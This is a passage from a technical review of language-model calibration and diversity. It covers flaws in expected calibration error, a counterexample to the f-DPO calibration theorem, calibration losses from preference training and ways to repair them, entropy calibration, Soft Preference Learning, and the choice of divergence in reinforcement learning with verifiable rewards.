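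Small samples inflate ECE because chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy, and taking absolute values stops these gaps from cancelling across bins. For a perfectly calibrated model with about 70% accuracy, tested on 256 items in ten equally full bins, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.07. Using more bins reduces the cancellation of overconfidence and underconfidence within each bin but increases the noise.

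The position of the bin edges can matter even with unlimited data. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common questions, where the answer to the first is always no and the answer to the second is always yes. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on both is perfectly calibrated. If the probabilities change to 0.499 on the first and 0.501 on the second, the exact ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. The binned ECE also jumps with ten bins, because there is an edge at 0.5, but it stays near zero with eleven, because both predictions fall in the middle bin.

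*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) uses the same example and credits the observation to earlier work. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) shows that the example starts from a special case, because with a finite set of inputs, exact ECE can jump only if the model gives several inputs exactly the same probability. Binning creates such ties on purpose. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats exact and binned ECE as fundamentally different measures, rather than treating binned ECE as an approximation of exact ECE.

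Smooth calibration error avoids the jump. For yes/no questions with outcome $y$ and predicted probability $p$, exact ECE equals the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[w(p)(y-p)]$ over all functions $w$ with values between $-1$ and $1$. In the example, the best $w$ switches from $-1$ to $1$ at $p=0.5$. Smooth calibration error allows only functions with a slope of at most 1, which rules out the switch, so its value there is on the order of 0.001.

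### Which probability, and right about what?

Papers use "calibration" for several properties of a language model:

| Kind | The model's probability | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Probability of one of two supplied responses | Which response people chose |
| Multiple choice | Probability of each answer letter | The correct letter |
| Sampled meaning | Share of sampled answers with the most common meaning | Whether that meaning is correct |
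| Stated confidence | A number or hedge in the model's own text | Whether the answer is correct |
| Entropy | Entropy of the model's generated text | The model's log loss on human text |

Calibration on preference pairs measures how well a model's probabilities match people's preferences. If 60% of raters prefer a fluent but false response to a dull but accurate one, a calibrated model assigns a 60% probability to a rater preferring the false response. A model could therefore be perfectly calibrated on such pairs and still be badly overconfident about facts.

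In multiple choice, a single token contains the whole answer. Answers to open questions have to be grouped by meaning, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings that mean the same thing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them this way. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

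Stated confidence is a separate output with its own errors. For example, a model might write that it is 60% sure of an answer that appears in 99% of its samples. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes recent methods that train models to give a confidence score or hedge alongside each answer, but proposes calibrating the sampled answers directly.

### The f-DPO experiment on preference pairs

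Wang and colleagues measured calibration on Anthropic's HH preference data. They trained Pythia 2.8B with reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon, forward KL and three alpha-divergences, each at $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The test was to predict which of two responses people had chosen, so it doesn't measure whether the models became overconfident about facts.

Wang and colleagues report that ECE rose during training and rose less at higher $\beta$, but they don't rank the divergences. Their figure has one panel for each divergence, with a smoothed curve for each $\beta$. Readers can compare values of $\beta$ within a panel, but comparing panels at the same $\beta$ would confound the type of penalty with its strength.

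The effect of $\beta$ may come largely from how the experiment turned model scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues say they used exponentials of normalized scores for the chosen and rejected responses. This most naturally means that they rescaled the policy's probabilities for the two responses to sum to 1. The f-DPO loss trains a different quantity, the preference probability implied by the reward.

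These two probabilities can differ greatly in a perfectly trained model. Take the earlier case of two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, with a reward gap of 1, so that people choose the better one 73% of the time. At the exact optimum, the implied preference probability is 73% for every divergence and every $\beta$, but the policy's own probability for the better response is:

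| $\beta$ | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon, as f-DPO defines it | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 95.2% |
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 98.8% | 87.2% |
| 0.9 | 75.2% | 86.8% | 72.3% |

On this pair, a reverse KL policy that has learned people's preferences exactly has an ECE of 0.27 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.02 at $\beta=0.9$. The same pattern appears in the experiment, so the rise in ECE need not mean that the model has lost information about how much people disagree. Moving the policy toward the optimum would also raise ECE.

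The table also shows that a comparison could easily favor forward KL, whose ECE at $\beta=0.1$ is the lowest of the three (0.22) because its penalty is stronger there. Real responses are long, and the reference model rarely assigns two of them equal probability, so the actual numbers would differ. If the scores were implied rewards instead of log-probabilities, the loss would train the tested probability directly, and a rising ECE on held-out pairs would suggest overfitting.

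### The f-DPO theorem

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical link between divergence and calibration. For two policies, their theorem for KL is

$$\mathrm{ECE}(\pi_1)-\mathrm{ECE}(\pi_2)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|x)\big)}\Big].$$

With $\pi_2$ as the reference model, this bound seems to guarantee that a well-calibrated model stays well calibrated if fine-tuning moves it very little. ECE never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative once its right-hand side reaches 1, which happens at a KL of 1/8 if KL is the same for every prompt. The film-review plots extend to a KL of 20, where the bound is 12.6. For Jensen–Shannon divergence in its usual averaged form, the bound is $4\sqrt{2D}$, which is uninformative once $D$ reaches 1/32.

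The proof has a more serious problem, because it replaces ECE with a stricter quantity. It compares the model's probability for each answer to each prompt with the true probability $\pi^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\big|\pi^*(y|x)-\pi(y|x)\big|\Big].$$

ECE averages over all predictions with the same confidence before taking the absolute value, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. This prompt-level error has no such cancellation, so it is at least as large as ECE. A limit on how much the prompt-level error can change does not limit the change in ECE.

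An original check, adapted from the two-question example above, shows that the theorem fails for exact ECE. Take two equally likely prompts, one whose answer is certainly yes and one whose answer is certainly no. A model that says 50/50 on both has an ECE of 0. Now raise its probability of "yes" to $0.5+\varepsilon$ on the first prompt and $0.5+2\varepsilon$ on the second. Following the definition in the f-DPO paper, draw the model's answer at random from its probabilities instead of taking the most likely one. Each possible answer now has its own confidence level and is either always right or always wrong, so every gap is close to 0.5. For $\varepsilon=0.001$:

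| Measure | 50/50 model | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ECE | 0 | 0.5005 |
| ECE with ten bins | 0 | 0.0015 |
| Prompt-level error | 0.5 | 0.5005 |
| Largest increase the KL bound allows | | 0.006 |

The average KL between the two models is only 0.000005. Exact ECE nevertheless rises about 80 times as much as the theorem permits.

The bound does hold for prompt-level error, which rises by only 0.0005. But this error was already 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated model, because the model didn't know the answers. A reference model with low ECE can therefore still have high prompt-level error, and the argument works only if that error starts low.

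The bound holds for exact ECE if neither model assigns the same probability twice. Each confidence level then corresponds to one answer to one prompt, so ECE equals prompt-level error. This result has little practical use, because nobody can estimate exact ECE from single answers under that condition.

The same bound holds for binned ECE as long as no prediction moves to another bin, but ECE can jump when a prediction crosses a bin edge. For example, if the probability of "yes" becomes 0.501 on the first prompt and 0.499 on the second, ECE with ten bins rises to 0.499.

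A version without these exceptions holds for smooth calibration error on yes/no questions. Gopalan and Hu prove that this error changes by at most twice the average change in the predicted probability. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, which the f-DPO proof also uses, their result limits the increase in error to the average of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The basic idea of Wang and colleagues, that a small enough move preserves calibration, is therefore right for this measure. However, the bound is uninformative from a KL of 1/2, where it reaches 1, the largest possible error.

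None of these bounds explains the experiment on preference pairs, because the training divergence covers all possible responses and the test compares only two. Suppose the reference model gives both responses a probability of $10^{-40}$, as it might for long texts. Making one of them 1,000 times less likely barely changes the KL, but it moves the two-way prediction from 50% to 99.9%.

### Calibration before and after preference training

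Interest in calibration grew after OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that later training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, made its calibration worse. Later studies of open models have often found the same pattern.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose a reason why base models, which have only been pretrained, are well calibrated. Suppose a model gives one meaning 70% of its probability on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its log loss by lowering that meaning's probability whenever it reaches 70%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They conjecture that pretraining makes the adjustments a model can easily learn, which requires the model to predict roughly how its answers will split between meanings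 before it begins to write.

More than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics largely support the conjecture. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. The comparison most relevant to preference training uses three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned model were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. This comparison separates the effect of DPO from that of supervised fine-tuning, but covers only one model family.

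Miscalibration can also mean too little confidence. When base models reasoned step by step on grade-school mathematics, their most common final answer was almost always right, but many samples ended with a different answer.

The reward-minus-penalty objective can create overconfidence. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 60% on questions where A is right 60% of the time, and the reward model scores A 0.2 higher than the alternative whether or not A is right. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy chooses A 92% of the time under reverse KL and 85% under forward KL, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Forward KL appears better calibrated only because its penalty is stronger at this $\beta$. As in the earlier two-output examples, the two policies would be the same at equal average reward.

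In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) measured larger changes on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. The last column of this table isn't in their paper. It is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin.

| Model | Accuracy, base | ECE, base | Accuracy, instruct | ECE, instruct | Implied confidence, instruct |
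|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 0.02 | 29.8% | 0.64 | 94% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 0.02 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 93% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 0.04 | 47.8% | 0.48 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 0.06 | 28.1% | 0.33 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 0.06 | 43.1% | 0.45 | 88% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so most of the increase in ECE came from higher confidence. On GPQA, another difficult test, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. Among the instruction-tuned Gemma models, ECE falls with size because the larger models are right more often, not because their implied confidence falls. A comparison of divergences could be misleading for the same reason, since one trained model could have a lower ECE only because it is more accurate.

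These models are the developers' official releases, which combine several kinds of training, so the table can't show how much of the damage came from preference training. Confidence may also depend on the wording of the question. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrases than the base version, which was already well calibrated on individual paraphrases.

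### Repairing calibration afterward

The simplest way to correct miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number chosen on validation data. It makes every answer less certain but doesn't change the ranking of the options, so accuracy stays the same.

Xiao and colleagues compared it with calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT). They trained preference-tuned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions to predict the correct letter, using the ordinary log loss. Their test measured confidence ECE, which considers only the model's top answer, and classwise ECE, which checks the probabilities of all four letters. These are the results on 2,000 test questions from the same datasets as the training questions, for the three models that had been through DPO:

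| Model | Confidence ECE: DPO | Temperature scaling | CFT | Classwise ECE: DPO | Temperature scaling | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | **0.024** | 0.095 | **0.034** | 0.058 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | **0.054** | 0.087 | **0.036** | 0.080 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | **0.065** | 0.091 | **0.040** | 0.071 |

CFT has the lowest confidence ECE for every model, but temperature scaling has the lowest classwise ECE. So the ranking of methods depends on the version of ECE, much as the ranking of divergences depends on which divergence the plot uses. On a separate dataset, CFT did better on classwise ECE for all three models and on confidence ECE for two, and the third was almost tied.

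CFT's ECE of 0.024 for the Tulu model is about as low as this test can detect. With 2,000 questions spread evenly over the eight bins a top answer can fall in, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance.

CFT also raised accuracy on these questions by two to four percentage points and had little effect on most measures of response quality. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the CFT versions beat the original Tulu, Olmo and Mistral models 52%, 62% and 47% of the time, respectively. Xiao and colleagues also tried a version that trained on the questions as well as the answers and added a penalty on calibration error. Accuracy rose to 83–85%, but confidence ECE was 0.09 to 0.10, higher than with CFT.

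They attribute the original overconfidence to "preference collapse". If 60% of people prefer one response, DPO may push the model's preference for it well above 60%, and this tendency to favor a single option then carries over to multiple-choice questions. The high confidence fits this account, but the repair experiments don't test it, since training on correct answers would probably reduce overconfidence whatever its cause.

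Hu and colleagues restored some calibration without any further training. They merged each instruction-tuned model with its base model by interpolating between their weights, with a coefficient $\lambda$ that runs from 0 for the base model to 1 for the tuned one. These are two of their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | Merge | Accuracy: base | Tuned | Merged | ECE: tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
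| BBH | $\lambda=0.9$ | 46.5% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 0.198 | 0.074 |
| GPQA | $\lambda=0.7$ | 31.5% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 0.320 | 0.065 |

The reductions in ECE are large, but the gains in accuracy are less certain. The results come from favorable values of $\lambda$ in a sweep, and choosing the best of several merges inflates its score. Hu and colleagues report that a default $\lambda$ of 0.5 also works well across tests. On NoveltyBench, which measures how varied and useful generated answers are, merging Gemma-3-12B produced models with a better balance than the tuned model. Merging also undoes some of the tuning, and instruction-following fell and toxicity rose as the merged models approached the base model.

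*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* reports that reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards usually worsens calibration, and it changes the reward to correct this. The method samples several answers to each question. It gives correct answers extra reward for agreeing with the others, and wrong answers extra reward for disagreeing, so that agreement becomes a sign that an answer is right. This suits questions with one correct answer, but on open-ended tasks a bonus for agreement would directly discourage variety.

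These studies compare stages of training or methods of repair, and none varies the divergence penalty, but they suggest a useful control for experiments that do. If one fitted temperature removes the difference in ECE between a reverse KL model and a forward KL model, the models differed mainly in how sharp their probabilities were, which a developer can adjust without retraining.

### Entropy calibration

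For open-ended text there is often no correct answer to check. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, instead compare a model's uncertainty about its own text with its errors on human text. A model $\pi$ is entropy calibrated if

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi(y|x)\big]}_{\text{entropy of its own text}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}\big[-\log\pi(y|x)\big]}_{\text{log loss on human text}},$$

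averaged over prompts, where $p^*$ is the distribution of human text.

Suppose people continue a sentence in two ways equally often, and a model gives the two continuations 90% and 10%. Its entropy is 0.33, lower than its log loss of 1.20, so it is overconfident. If people always chose one continuation and the model gave it 60% and the other 40%, the entropy would be 0.67, higher than the log loss of 0.51, so the model would be underconfident. As with ECE, an uninformative model can score perfectly. If a model gives every token in a vocabulary of size $V$ the same probability, its entropy and log loss are both $\log V$ per token.

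Cao and colleagues tested base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, stories and programs. The models' entropy was generally too high, and it grew as the generated text got longer. The researchers attribute this to accumulating errors, in which an unusual token leads the model into unfamiliar text, where it becomes even less certain. Larger models were only slightly better on articles and stories, but the improvement on programs was clearer.

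Instruction tuning and lowering the temperature both reduce entropy, but they also increase log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues treat this increase as a loss of diversity because the model covers less of what people write. They conclude that current methods reduce diversity when they calibrate entropy. Instruction tuning also left the largest models with too little entropy.

In theory, the trade-off is avoidable. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure can calibrate entropy without increasing log loss if it can accurately predict how uncertain the model will be after each possible next token. The procedure adjusts each token's probability according to that prediction. It requires too much computation to be practical, because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

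In their f-DPO study, Wang and colleagues count the higher entropy of their forward KL dialogue model as greater diversity. But their base model, Pythia 2.8B, is one of the models whose entropy Cao and colleagues found to be too high, at least on the three datasets they tested. Some reduction in entropy could therefore be an improvement. Log loss on human-written replies would show which model's entropy is closer to the right level, but the f-DPO study doesn't report it.

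## Does another divergence improve the trade-off or only move along it?

Developers can already give up some reward for more variety by raising $\beta$ or the sampling temperature. A new divergence is therefore useful only if it gives more variety at the same reward, or more reward at the same variety.

In the earlier example with three equally likely outputs and $\beta=0.1$, the forward KL policy had more entropy than the reverse KL policy but less reward. Sampling the reverse KL policy at a temperature of 2.71, which requires no retraining, lowers its reward to 0.945, the same as forward KL's, and raises its entropy to 0.743, above forward KL's 0.672.

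A fair test compares whole trade-off curves. For each divergence, researchers would train models at several values of $\beta$, save checkpoints during training, and sample each checkpoint at several temperatures. They would then compare each method's frontier at equal reward, using the same number of settings for every method. A new method should also beat a simple mixture of two existing models. A developer can choose between the two at random for each prompt and, by adjusting the probabilities, get any weighted average of their rewards and of their per-prompt diversity scores. A third model that falls below the straight line between those two offers a worse trade-off than the mixture.

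The f-DPO dialogue table falls short of this test, because it has only one model per divergence.

### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep the ingredients of reverse KL but weight them separately. By the identity given earlier, reverse KL is the cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$, which is high when the policy writes text that the reference model finds unlikely, minus the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$. In the usual objective, $\beta$ multiplies both. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives the entropy its own coefficient $\alpha$, which has nothing to do with alpha-divergences:

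$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Slocum and colleagues were concerned about what the usual objective does when people disagree. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B. A reward model that fits these choices scores A higher than B by $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4$. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $e^{(\log 4)/\beta} = 4^{1/\beta}$. If the two responses are equally likely under the reference model, $\beta=1$ gives odds of 4 to 1, so the policy chooses A over B 80% of the time, matching people's preferences. At $\beta=0.1$ the odds become $4^{10}$, about a million to one, and the policy chooses A 99.9999% of the time.

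With SPL, the optimal probability of a response preferred by a share $p$ of people is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\beta/\alpha}\;p^{1/\alpha}.$$

SPL reduces to ordinary DPO when $\alpha=\beta$. When $\alpha=1$, the model matches the population's preferences, apart from any remaining influence of the reference model. SPL is also equivalent to adding an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha-\beta$ to the reverse KL penalty, the method that GX-Chen and colleagues analyzed.

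Raising $\alpha$ resembles raising $\beta$ in ordinary DPO. The two changes have the same effect when the reference model assigns both responses equal probability, but their effects differ otherwise. The table shows how often the optimal policy produces a response that 80% of people prefer, as calculated from the formula.

| Entropy coefficient | Either method, reference 50% | DPO with $\beta=\alpha$, reference 10% | SPL with $\beta=0.1$, reference 10% |
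|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.999% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 80% | 31% | 76% |

A large $\beta$ in DPO returns the policy to the reference model, while a large $\alpha$ in SPL moves it toward the population's preferences. An experiment would need to compare SPL with DPO at larger values of $\beta$ to show that SPL improves the trade-off, but Slocum and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 throughout.

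Matching the population's preferences isn't always desirable. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's HH data, and much of this disagreement may be noise. If so, a policy that exaggerates the majority view removes errors, much as a majority vote would.

### SPL against temperature and f-DPO

In their main experiment, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, on the HH data. They trained SPL models with $\alpha/\beta$ between 1 and 11 and compared them with a DPO model sampled at temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured embedding distance, logical disagreement and differences in content, using GPT-4o mini to judge the last two. They measured quality by the score from a separate reward model, the cross-entropy from the reference model, and the win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly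 technical queries.

These measures give nine pairings of quality with diversity, and SPL had the better frontier in all nine. For example, when asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model often reused the same name and family relationship. At a temperature of 1.4, its stories varied more but contained many strings that weren't words. SPL with $\alpha/\beta=2$ gave similar variety with much less garbled text.

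SPL's lead was smaller against better sampling methods. Min-p sampling, for example, discards any token much less likely than the most likely one, which makes high temperatures safer. Against the DPO model with min-p, top-p or top-k sampling, SPL did best in six of the nine pairings. Three of the nine measure quality by cross-entropy, which SPL penalizes directly in training, unlike a change of temperature.

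Slocum and colleagues attribute the better text to $\alpha/\beta$ acting as a "global" temperature. In theory, SPL raises the DPO policy's probability of each whole response to the power $\beta/\alpha$, then rescales the results to sum to one, whereas ordinary temperature does this token by token. Global scaling keeps responses in the same order of probability, so the DPO policy's most likely response remains the most likely.

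That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a model's best response can remain its most likely one even if the model writes bad responses most of the time. Suppose a model starts with a good opening 90% of the time and always finishes it the same way. The other 10% of the time, it starts badly and continues in one of 100 equally likely ways. At an ordinary temperature of 2, it writes a bad response 25% of the time. At a global temperature of 2, it does so 77% of the time, because scaling raises the probability of each of the 100 bad responses separately. A more likely reason for SPL's readable text is that its loss, like DPO's, is computed only on responses in the preference data. Training can spread probability among those readable responses without making every unlikely token more likely.

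SPL also improved calibration on two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU. The DPO model had a higher expected calibration error than the supervised model it started from. Raising $\alpha/\beta$ reduced the error, eventually below the supervised model's, with little change in accuracy. This shows that $\alpha$ can correct DPO's overconfidence, but a developer could probably get most of the same benefit by rescaling the DPO model's probabilities. Each answer on these tests is a single letter, so a global temperature and an ordinary one do almost the same thing, and Slocum and colleagues say that ordinary temperature scaling works well for the next token on multiple-choice questions.

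The appendix adds f-DPO to the chat comparison, using seven alpha-divergences from $\alpha=0$ (reverse KL) to $\alpha=1$ (forward KL). Slocum and colleagues plot the results but don't describe or quantify how f-DPO compared with SPL. All seven models used $\beta=0.1$, so each step toward forward KL changed the penalty's shape and made it stronger. An f-DPO model could fall below SPL's curve because of its divergence or because $\beta=0.1$ is a poor choice for it.

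### Success over many attempts

For mathematics and code, researchers often measure variety indirectly with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. To estimate it, researchers generate $n\ge k$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

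The formula gives the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ include a correct one. The final score is the average of this chance over problems.

Pass@k depends only on how often the model solves each problem, so it doesn't measure variety among correct answers. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 26% and its pass@256 is 99.7%. If training changes the two rates to 90% and 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 61%. Pass@256 falls because the model now rarely solves the second problem, and it would fall by the same amount whether or not the model's correct answers became more alike.

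Under a pass/fail reward, the policy that optimizes the training objective raises the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones on every prompt, for any f-divergence and any $\beta$. Its success rate therefore never falls below the reference model's, and pass@k should rise at every $k$ on the training problems. If pass@k falls, the cause must be imperfect training or poor generalization to new problems.

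Slocum and colleagues tested SPL this way on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). They started from a supervised version of Mistral-7B and an existing DPO recipe, but raised its $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 because that substantially improved problem-solving. These are the results on the hardest problems:

| Model | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@128 | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@128 |
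|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 1.0 | 1.43% | 48.8% | 0.86% | 28.0% |
| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 1.24% | 54.1% | 0.85% | 30.6% |
| DPO, temperature 1.2 | 0.59% | 21.7% | 0.35% | 21.3% |
| SPL, $\alpha/\beta=1.1$ | 1.24% | 58.3% | 0.78% | 29.2% |
| SPL, $\alpha/\beta=1.2$ | 0.91% | 43.1% | 0.85% | 31.9% |

SPL has the best pass@128 on both datasets, but at a different setting on each. With $\alpha/\beta=1.1$, it leads DPO at temperature 1.1 by 4.3 points on GSM8K but trails it by 1.5 on MATH. The test used 200 problems from each dataset, so if a third of them were hard, the 4.3-point gap is about three hard problems. On problems of medium difficulty, DPO at temperature 1 did best at every number of attempts. When both methods also used min-p sampling, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL on the hard MATH problems.

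SPL thus has a clear advantage over plain temperature scaling in chat, and a small, uncertain one over the best sampling methods in mathematics.

### Divergences with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and gives a pass/fail reward. RLVR usually raises pass@1, but pass@k at large $k$ often falls below the starting model's. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute much of this decline to reverse KL and propose forward KL or Jensen–Shannon instead.

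Their method first has the starting model try each training problem eight times. Problems it solves at least six times (seven for the stronger of their two main models) count as easy. On the remaining problems, the model trains on the reward with no penalty. On the easy ones, it trains only to minimize the divergence from the starting model, estimated from a stored correct response.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one dataset, Bird, to turn questions into SQL database queries. They then tested the models on Bird, on a second SQL dataset, Spider, and on six mathematics tests unrelated to the training. In the table, "greedy" is the accuracy of a single answer made by always choosing the most likely token. GRPO and its variant DAPO had no divergence penalty, and the reverse KL model was DAPO with a penalty on every problem. The mathematics column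 averages pass@8, pass@16 and pass@64 scores.

| Model | Bird greedy | Bird pass@16 | Spider greedy | Spider pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL, coefficient 0.01 | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL, coefficient 0.01 | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
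| Jensen–Shannon, coefficient 0.2 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL are practically tied. Outside the training data, forward KL is well ahead on every measure, so its models didn't simply trade accuracy for coverage. But the runs differ in more than their divergence, because the reverse KL run earned reward on the easy problems and had a penalty on the hard ones, while the other two did the opposite.

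Li and colleagues also ran some divergences with the same split of problems and the same coefficient, 0.01, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the study. Alpha here runs from 0 (reverse KL) to 1 (forward KL).

| Divergence on the easy problems | Bird greedy | Bird pass@16 | Spider greedy | Spider pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 82.5 |
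| Alpha = 0.8 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 75.8 | 83.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 59.8 | 68.1 | 76.4 | 80.8 |

The strength of the penalty could explain the apparent improvement toward forward KL, where pass@16 rises steadily and greedy accuracy doesn't fall. When Li and colleagues raised the Jensen–Shannon coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 and then 0.2, pass@16 on Bird rose from 68.1 to 70.9 to 72.4, moving Jensen–Shannon from last place to first. Greedy accuracy rose too. An alpha of 0.2 might also do better with a larger coefficient, but the study doesn't report that run. Li and colleagues did try several coefficients for the reverse KL baseline, and above 0.02 it no longer beat DAPO on Bird.

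Unlike the other losses, the forward KL loss also keeps pushing a stored response's probability above its original value. For a stored response with probability ratio $u=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the Jensen–Shannon loss is lowest at $u=1$, so it has no further effect once the response is back at its original probability. The forward KL loss is $-\log u$, which keeps falling as $u$ grows. Averaged over many samples from the starting model, the two losses would behave alike near that model. With one stored response per problem, forward KL amounts to ordinary supervised training on correct answers, which Li and colleagues describe as a form of experience replay. The benefit may come from repeated training on correct solutions as much as from any property of forward KL.

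A variant that uses every problem in both parts of the training is closer to the reverse KL setup. On Bird, this variant with Jensen–Shannon scored 57.4 with greedy decoding and 76.6 on pass@16, compared with 60.0 and 71.8 for reverse KL, so its greedy accuracy was lower but its coverage was higher. On Spider it scored higher on both measures, with 71.8 and 90.3 compared with 71.0 and 80.6. The two setups still used different coefficients, and only the Jensen–Shannon training included rehearsal of stored answers.

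In another test, they built a starting model that wrote SQL solutions in five styles. After training with reverse KL, most of its outputs were in a single style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mixture. Under a pass/fail reward, the optimal reverse KL policy keeps equally correct styles in their original proportions, so the collapse shows that training did not reach that optimum. A developer may still have reason to choose forward KL if it makes this collapse less likely.

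Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with models trained on mathematics. They used the same Llama model as before and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger model that specializes in mathematics. The scores are averages over seven tests.

| Model | Llama, single attempt | Llama, many attempts | Qwen, single attempt | Qwen, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0 | 55.1 | 22.3 | 65.4 |
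| GRPO | 20.9 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 67.7 |
| Reverse KL | 20.1 | 49.6 | 40.6 | 68.0 |
| Forward KL | 21.3 | 54.4 | 41.4 | 70.4 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 22.1 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 70.7 |

Both alternatives beat reverse KL in every column, but some of the gaps depend on very few problems. Forward KL's 2.4-point lead over reverse KL in the last column comes entirely from two 30-problem tests, where it solved five more problems in total. On the other five tests, its gains and losses cancel out.

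A larger, 32-billion-parameter SQL model gave similar results. On Bird, Jensen–Shannon scored 70.5 with greedy decoding and 81.9 on pass@16, against 69.9 and 79.2 for DAPO. However, that experiment did not include a reverse KL model.

### The alpha-divergence frontier

Kruszewski and colleagues plotted an explicit frontier between precision, measured by pass@1, and coverage, measured by pass@256. They use f-DPG to fit the filtered model, so all the divergences share the same target. Alpha runs in the opposite direction here, from 0 for forward KL to 1 for reverse KL.

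In one study, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 10,000 theorems in the formal language Lean and tested on 200 others. Raising alpha from 0.25 toward 1 increased precision and reduced coverage, so changing alpha mostly traded one for the other. At 0.995 and above, the model was as precise as one trained with standard reinforcement learning and usually had somewhat better coverage. At 0.25, it had the best coverage of any method in the study and was also more precise than the starting model.

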